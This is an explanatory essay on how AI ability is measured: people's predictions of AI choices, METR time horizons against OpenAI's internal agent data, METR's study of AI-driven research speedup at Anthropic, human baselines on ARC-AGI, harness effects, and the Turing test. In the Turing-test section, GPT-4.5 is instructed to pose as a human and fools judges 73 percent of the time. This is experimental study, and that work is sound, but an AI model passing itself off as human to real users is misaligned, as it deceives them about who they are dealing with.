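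Participants in this study judged an unnamed, hypothetical model; they did not rely on GPT-4 for important work. The researchers then combined a statistical model of those judgments with the real models' answers. People might learn where a system fails over weeks of use. Even so, the study shows how a better system can produce worse results even when its test scores are accurate.

### Expecting an AI to choose as a human would

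Many decisions, such as whether to take $100 today or $120 next month, have no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on what people expect an AI to choose in such cases. Participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategic games. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to GPT-4o's average choice.

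The researchers distinguish two mistakes. **Anthropomorphic projection** is expecting the AI to choose as people in general do, and **self-projection** is expecting it to choose as you would yourself. Their model of a person's prediction is:

prediction = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × AI's bias

The AI's bias is the difference between its choice and the average human choice. Someone who predicts the AI correctly has *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. A lower *r* means more anthropomorphic projection, and a higher *ρ* means more self-projection.

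Suppose people invest an average of $40 out of $100 in a risky project, while the AI invests $70, a bias of $30. If people predict on average that the AI will invest $46, they have noticed only $6 of that bias, so *r* is 6/30, or 0.2. A participant who would invest $60 herself and has a *ρ* of 0.5 would predict $56, which is $46 plus half of the $20 difference between her own choice and the human average.

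He and his colleagues found both mistakes. On every problem, the average prediction was substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants' individual predictions were also highly correlated with their own choices. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that experience made much difference to how strongly participants projected their own preferences. Another group, who predicted other people's choices, projected their own preferences to a similar degree but were much more accurate.

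These mistakes can make an improvement in AI harmful. He and colleagues measure a person's loss by the square of the distance between the ideal choice and the actual one. In the simplest case, someone with average preferences who notices only half of the AI's bias (*r* = 0.5) will perceive only a quarter of the loss. Suppose she would lose 10 points in time and errors by making a decision herself, and 60 by leaving it to the AI. She thinks she would lose only 15 with the AI, so she decides for herself and loses 10. Then the developer improves the AI, and the true loss from using it falls to 36. She now expects to lose only 9 with the AI, so she hands over the decision and loses 36.

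### What these experiments show about current systems

The AI systems in all three studies are old. Kelly and colleagues used language models from before January 2023, Vafa and colleagues' leading model was GPT-4, and He and colleagues still used GPT-4o in the April 2026 version of their paper. Some findings depend on those models' weaknesses, and others are about people.

The claim that people overrate AI at trivia is the most dated. Kelly and colleagues chose models that did no better than people, but a current model would answer most of those questions correctly. Someone who expects it to get three more right than they do might now be underestimating it. The finding that people expect an AI to be about equally good at every topic is about people rather than model performance, but the participants had known about ChatGPT for only a few weeks, and people today may have learned from experience.

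Vafa and colleagues never named a model in their study, so participants' judgments can't depend on any particular model's flaws. The warning about more capable models, however, does depend on the flaws of the model in question. People's overconfidence will do little harm if a new model makes almost no mistakes on the questions they choose to give it, but the same problem could return on harder work if its performance there is still uneven.

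He and colleagues expect anthropomorphic projection to vary between models, because it matters only when an AI chooses differently from people. If a future system made the same choices as the average person, projecting human choices onto it would cause no error. Self-projection is more likely to persist, because two people with opposite tastes may each expect the same chatbot to share their own. Unless it adapts to each user, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the chatbot is.

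### How the same habit leads to opposite mistakes

People who generalize from humans to machines can expect either too much or too little. Suppose that 90 percent of people who can do one task can also do a second, while only 10 percent of those who fail the first can do the second. Someone who applies these figures to an AI will give it a 90 percent chance at the second task after seeing it succeed at the first, or a 10 percent chance after seeing it fail. If the two abilities are unrelated in the AI and its true chance is 50 percent, the estimate will be 40 points too high in the first case and too low by the same amount in the second.

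If equal numbers of users had each experience, their average expectation would be 50 percent. In a survey, the public would appear to have judged the AI perfectly, even though every respondent was badly wrong.

The examples people see therefore partly determine which mistake is more common. A company's demonstration of an AI solving an olympiad problem encourages viewers to overestimate the AI's simpler skills, while a widely shared AI-generated picture of a hand with six fingers encourages them to underestimate its harder ones. Another experiment, which He and colleagues attribute to Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), found that people judge what is difficult for a language model by what is difficult for humans. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that an example affects only some expectations, since most people draw no conclusion about tasks that seem unrelated to it. For example, a chatbot's mistake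 in long division may lower a user's opinion of its algebra, but it probably won't stop her from asking it for a poem.

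## Whether test results predict what AI can do at work

Companies and forecasters also generalize from one kind of task to another when they use test results to predict how useful AI will be at work. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave them a way to check by publishing how often AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, finish tasks that the companies' researchers give them. The agents did much worse on these tasks than the best-known benchmark trend implies. That autumn, an outside study of Anthropic concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because its researchers were using AI.

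### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability in human working time. METR asks people with relevant skills to do tasks in areas such as programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR only estimates the length.

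METR then gives the same tasks to the AI and fits a logistic curve, which converts a task's length into a probability of success:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of the length, so doubling a task from two minutes to four reduces the odds of success by the same proportion as doubling it from two hours to four.

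In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a record 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers determine the rest of the curve and give a *β* of about 0.585, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

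| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 2 hours | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.74 to 1 | 43% |

An employer who needs nine successes in ten could therefore rely on this model only for tasks of up to about seven minutes, even though its headline horizon was nearly five hours. For 99 successes in 100, the curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is too short for most useful work and probably reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

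The 50 and 80 percent horizons are far apart because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for an AI. If only length mattered, the model would complete every task up to a certain length and fail every longer one, so the two horizons would be the same. The choice of success rate can also change how much a new model seems to improve on older ones. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent, but The Decoder notes that its 80 percent horizon was about the same as those of older models.

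In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, as *METR Time Horizons* explains. Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was 289 minutes on the old set and 320 minutes on the new one. In May, METR reported that Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

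Forecasters often estimate a newer model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did this for Mythos Preview. It started from the 12-hour horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and calculated that the rise in ECI corresponded to 2.86 doublings of the horizon, which gives 87 hours. METR's result of at least 16 hours neither confirms nor refutes that estimate.

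### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

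OpenAI also said in this post that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of an intern allows for human direction, so this claim is compatible with agents needing help on a day's work.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that from March to October, the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly between kinds of work. The table adds two figures, for technical questions and for building environments, from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

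| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks in the last row, the agents would succeed 52 percent of the time. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The trend could also understate improvement if researchers trust better agents with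 harder work.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies about nine and six hours. Both are well above the three hours METR has measured.

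Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The table below shows a rough check of this, made by fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published success rates for the two task lengths, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Time to double |
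|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Progress therefore looks rapid at a 50 percent success rate and slow at 80 percent. A five-month doubling time is only somewhat slower than the benchmark trend of about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The 80 percent results agree with Naam's, but they are fragile because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If agents had completed 33 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the curve would be steeper and the 80 percent horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50 percent horizon would barely change.

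Naam's argument depends more on the rate of growth than on the present gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents' horizon on OpenAI's tasks would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months if it doubled every four months, but in about eight years if it doubled every 19 months.

### Possible reasons for the gap

METR and OpenAI use the same unit, human working time, but they measure different things.

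| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set with clear scoring rules | Whatever researchers give the agents |
| Human time | Mostly from timing people | Estimates |
| Success | Mostly automatic scoring | Judgments by an AI classifier, without uncertain cases |
| AI systems | One named model at a time | Whichever agents staff use |

The people METR times are skilled programmers, but they usually don't know the particular project. Someone who works on the same code every day can fix a problem much faster. Naam says that METR knew about this difference and that estimates of it run as high as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who might finish the same tasks in a tenth of the time, Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon could shrink from 186 minutes to about 19, close to Naam's 16.

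That calculation uses the largest estimate of the difference, and OpenAI's October agents were probably more capable than Mythos Preview. So familiarity with the code may explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from differences between benchmark tasks and real requests. Benchmark tasks, like those in RE-Bench, tend to be tidy, whereas a researcher may ask for something vague, change her mind, or want code that fits a large system with undocumented conventions. METR also removes tasks that turn out to be flawed, but nobody filters a researcher's requests in this way.

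OpenAI's data also lack a human success rate. Agents that complete 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks are half as successful as researchers if researchers would complete 70 percent of the tasks as first specified, but only about a third as successful if researchers would complete nearly all of them. Naam tries to account for this by adjusting for impossible requests, but the adjustment is no substitute for watching people attempt the tasks.

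The scoring rule can make a similar difference outside AI research. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a 2025 OpenAI test that used four-to-seven-hour tasks designed by professionals in fields such as finance, law and retail. Other experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which, and the humans won only narrowly. But AI agents completed only about one in four real assignments in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models were different and because a judge can prefer one of two reports even if a client would send both back.

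### METR's study inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published less about its agents' success on everyday tasks than OpenAI has, but it let METR examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They reviewed test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

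METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

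The result depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leaders. OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change for the industry. iXBT reports progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

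METR was very uncertain but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's conclusion about training compute, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up training any faster.

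METR also had less direct evidence of AI's contribution from informal Slack polls, in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's survey report of May 2026. But even if the employees were right, the company might speed up much less. If half of a model's development time is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half is waiting for experiments, development becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

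Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR had earlier tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming each new line was worth as much as an old one, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Agents may well write longer code than people do.

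According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

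In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic privately called a speedup of more than twofold plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the more cautious public wording could have affected how seriously outsiders took the risk.

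### Two interpretations of the evidence

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's study as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own successors, may be less than a year away. He says the speedup is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

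Naam accepts METR's finding that the index rose faster, but thinks the public should judge AI by its success at real tasks. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of those tasks by a factor of more than 100. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants it to publish the kind of data OpenAI has published.

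Naam could be right about agents' reliability even if Mowshowitz is right about the pace of research, because researchers can benefit from agents that often fail. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46 percent of the time, and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends 112 minutes on average instead of 180, so she works 1.6 times as fast. If checking took 83 minutes, she would save no time. The time saved despite failures may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents with such a short 80 percent horizon. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer's help.

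METR's study therefore supports expecting rapid improvement in test scores, at least at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a program or language model can grade. The data from OpenAI and Google support lower expectations for unsupervised work, although OpenAI's agents are improving quickly from that lower level. Neither METR's study nor these data show whether AI will soon be able to run a whole research program. OpenAI researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but iXBT reports that some ideas came from work with the company's coding agent, Codex.

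### A measurement that could settle the disagreement

To find out why benchmarks and real work give such different time horizons, a company could draw a random sample of all the tasks its researchers plan to do, before anyone decides which to give to AI. For each task, it would time one person who knows the project and one equally skilled person who doesn't. It would also have an AI agent do the task alone, and a reviewer would judge whether each result is usable without knowing who produced it. The same agent would then take METR's benchmark.

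If unfamiliarity with the project explains most of the gap, the agent's two horizons should be similar when both are calculated from the newcomers' times. If Naam is right that real work is much messier, the agent should still do far worse on the company's tasks. To see whether the gap is growing, the company would have to give later models the same tasks, because changes in what people delegate could otherwise affect the result.

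It should also record what each finished task costs, including the time people spend checking it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has proposed a cost-based horizon to show when agents become more expensive than people, but it covers only AI working alone. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic seems to come from people and AI working together.

Measuring AI's effect on the pace of research is harder, because people no longer want to work without it. METR used to randomly assign developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that early 2025 models slowed experienced developers down and that newer ones seemed to speed them up. It adds that this method had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held tasks back. According to METR's update on the trial, one developer said they avoided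 tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR's results therefore probably understated the speedup.

A company could instead randomly assign some research teams to its newest model and others to a year-old one, then compare how much each team's work improves the next system. Researchers would probably object less to using an older model than to having none. The trial would still tend to underestimate the newest model's effect, because an improvement found by one team would soon help the others.

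## How human baselines are made and how much they change the result

METR's time horizons depend on whose working time it measures, and human benchmark scores depend on similar choices. Reported human scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, range from about 50 to 100 percent, although nearly all of them come from the same round of testing.

### Choices behind a human score

Anyone measuring a human baseline must decide whom to test, what to pay them, how much time they get, which tools they may use, how many attempts they can make, and which score to report. Suppose ten people take a ten-question test, and each question is answered correctly by five of them. The average score is 50 percent. The best person might score 80 percent, and the group as a whole scores 100 percent because at least one person gets each question right. A model that scores 75 percent does better than the average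 person but worse than the best one.

Published baselines often leave these choices unclear. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of them in 2025 and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. Cowley, Natter and colleagues had argued in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that accurate claims about an algorithm depend on testing people rigorously on the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point.

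Human scores on Chollet's original ARC test vary widely depending on who takes it. Two people who tried its private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. *H-ARC* (2024) gave the 800 public tasks to online workers, who averaged 76.2 percent on the easier half and 64.2 percent on the harder half. For 790 of the 800 tasks, though, at least one worker found the solution within three attempts. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent in late 2024, or 88 percent with much more computing power. Both scores were above the workers' average on the harder half and below those of the two people who tried the private tasks, though the three sets of tasks were not identical.

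### The average of 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in a conference room for the second version, *ARC-AGI-2*. Each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. Some tasks have more than one grid to solve, and the researchers kept a task only if at least two people solved one or more of its grids within two attempts.

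That selection rule is the source of the claim that humans can solve every task. It is also compatible with several much lower scores.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Success rate on each final task, averaged over tasks |
| 66% | Share of all attempts at the final tasks that succeeded |
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded, including those at tasks later dropped |
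| 60% | "Average" score on ARC Prize's website |
| 53% or lower | Estimated average on the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models |

The 75 and 66 percent figures differ because some tasks had more attempts than others. If ten people try one task and four succeed, while two people try another and both succeed, the average success rate per task is 70 percent, but only half of all attempts succeed. The selection rule raises the higher figure, because a task that only two people tried was kept only if both solved it.

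The 60 percent figure is the hardest to trace. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes it as the average for "typical humans off the street". But a LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that ARC Prize's website doesn't make clear which tasks the figure covers. The LessWrong post estimates the last figure in the table from a chart showing that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. The average was 53 percent if nine people tried each task, or 48 percent if ten did.

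The two-solver rule also lets in some tasks that few people can do. If only a tenth of the population can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it is still about one in four. The rule therefore doesn't show that any one person could solve the whole set, and the LessWrong post's author knows of nobody who has.

On the other hand, the average may understate what people could do if they tried harder. According to the LessWrong post, someone with 90 minutes and a $5 reward per task earns the most by skipping hard puzzles. A tester who could solve a hard one in ten minutes might solve three easy ones instead.

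The choice of baseline also affects when AI appears to have caught up with humans. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent, about the same as the estimated human average on the semi-private tasks. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85 percent, above every average in the table. OpenAI reported a score of 95 percent for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model, still below the 100 percent that the testers achieved as a group.

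### The 100 and 48 percent on ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games, called environments, that come without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve 100 percent of the environments, while the best AI models of March 2026 scored below 1 percent, though these two percentages measure different things.

To produce the human figure, ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each environment, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. Each person got one attempt at a game they had never seen. ARC Prize decided against using records of online play because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, it couldn't be sure that a player's first recorded game was really their first. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two people completed every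 level.

Most individual attempts failed. In the results that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists for the 25 public environments, people completed 145 of 342 games, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the easiest environment, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private environments are more difficult, so people probably completed a smaller share of those games.

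An AI's score, by contrast, depends on how many actions it takes. For each level it completes, the calculation is roughly:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An AI that beats the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth can score at most 40 percent.

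By this measure, a person who completes every environment but needs one and a half times as many actions as the baseline on every level would score only 44 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI didn't explain its calculation, and it had a reason to want a lower human figure because its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had just scored 38 percent. But the estimate is plausible, because people completed 42 percent of the public games and also get credit for levels they beat before giving up. ARC Prize has published the replays, so others can check the estimate.

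The human baseline in the formula is also demanding. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level, but found that one lucky early choice could have too much effect, so it switched to the median of the players who *completed* the level. When their number is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. If four out of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best player of the ten. In the environment that only two of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level is the second-best of the 14. An AI that beats the "median human" on a hard level has therefore done better than most of the people who tried it.

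In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user called the comparison between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get a striking result. momom2 is right that the two numbers shouldn't be presented as scores on the same test, but the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. If OpenAI's estimate is correct, the average person scored 48 percent when the best AI scored 0.5 percent, though the AI was playing somewhat harder games.

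### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six reasoning-effort settings.

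| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

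OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness that ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

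These effects make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. Many news outlets, including TNW, reported that Astra had scored 99.9 percent compared with Sol's 7.8, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for a model released only a few months later.

Comparisons with people can also mislead. The average tester is probably worse at these games than Astra is with either harness, even though Astra's 62.7 percent is far below the humans' 100. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48 percent, on easier games than Astra played. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

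People were much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize calculates that each attempted game cost about $13 in participation fees. If people complete 42 percent of games and get a $5 bonus for each, a completed game costs about $35. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each.

### What counts as the same conditions

ARC Prize says that people and AI models received the same information, including a short prompt and a list of possible actions. The conditions differed in other ways.

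| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | A colored picture | A text description of the grid |
| Limit | 20 to 30 minutes per environment | Five times the human median number of actions per level |
| Memory | Whatever they remember | Depends on the harness |
| Tools | No scratch pad or code | None in ARC Prize's two main harnesses |

Some of these differences may not matter much. ARC Prize thinks the text format isn't holding models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on one game with a harness that researchers had designed around other public games. It also expects the limit on actions to have a negligible effect, since an AI that reaches the limit could earn at most 4 percent for that level. But an AI that is stopped on the second level never gets to try the later ones, which count for more, while a person who starts slowly can continue until time runs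 out.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes **competence**, the knowledge or ability that a person or machine has, from **performance**, what it shows under particular conditions. A tired speaker may make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, a machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the conditions kept it from showing that ability.

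Sol's original test was unfair to the machine in this sense, because the harness kept deleting what the machine had worked out. That was part of the reason for its low score, which seemed to show that it couldn't learn a new game. A fair human equivalent would be a relay in which a different person makes each move, with only the record of the game and earlier players' notes to go on. Ten intelligent people might do badly at this even if each of them could finish the game alone.

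A comparison can be unfair to people too. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as a measure of the model and its tools together. If Astra had beaten people under these conditions, the result might only have shown that code helps solve mazes.

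Critics can also score machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." Readers may make this mistake with the 100 percent human score on ARC-AGI-3 by assuming that a typical person can finish every game.

Neither of Astra's harnesses reproduces human conditions exactly. People remember why they made their last move, so the adapter is closer in that respect, but a model can keep a far more exact record of its reasoning than a person can. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter is better for judging how well Astra learns in ordinary use, since it relies on features any developer can use and OpenAI didn't design it for these games.

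This makes the adapter different from the harness that helped Opus 4.6. That harness relied on researchers' strategies for particular games, and the model still scored zero on another game when using it. Chollet is willing to accept settings like OpenAI's "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

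### The Turing test

In the Turing test, the human baseline is a person the machine has to imitate. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. People often treat this forecast as a pass mark that requires a machine to fool judges 30 percent of the time.

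In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge hold two text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with an AI. The judge had five minutes to decide which was the person. Judges who can't tell the two apart should choose the AI about half the time.

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
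|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to play a young, introverted person who uses slang. Without that persona, judges usually identified it as the machine, but that doesn't mean it couldn't sound human. Like Astra's score with a different harness, the change shows that a result can depend as much on the setup as on the model.

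The 73 percent also means that judges picked the real person only 27 percent of the time, so the test must measure how well each participant fits judges' idea of a person. In Jones and Bergen's earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges spoke to one participant at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of its conversations, and real people to be human in only 67 percent of theirs. The 2025 format makes the machine and a person compete directly, so its results can't be compared directly with those from 2024, when the machine's score was compared with the human score of 67 percent.

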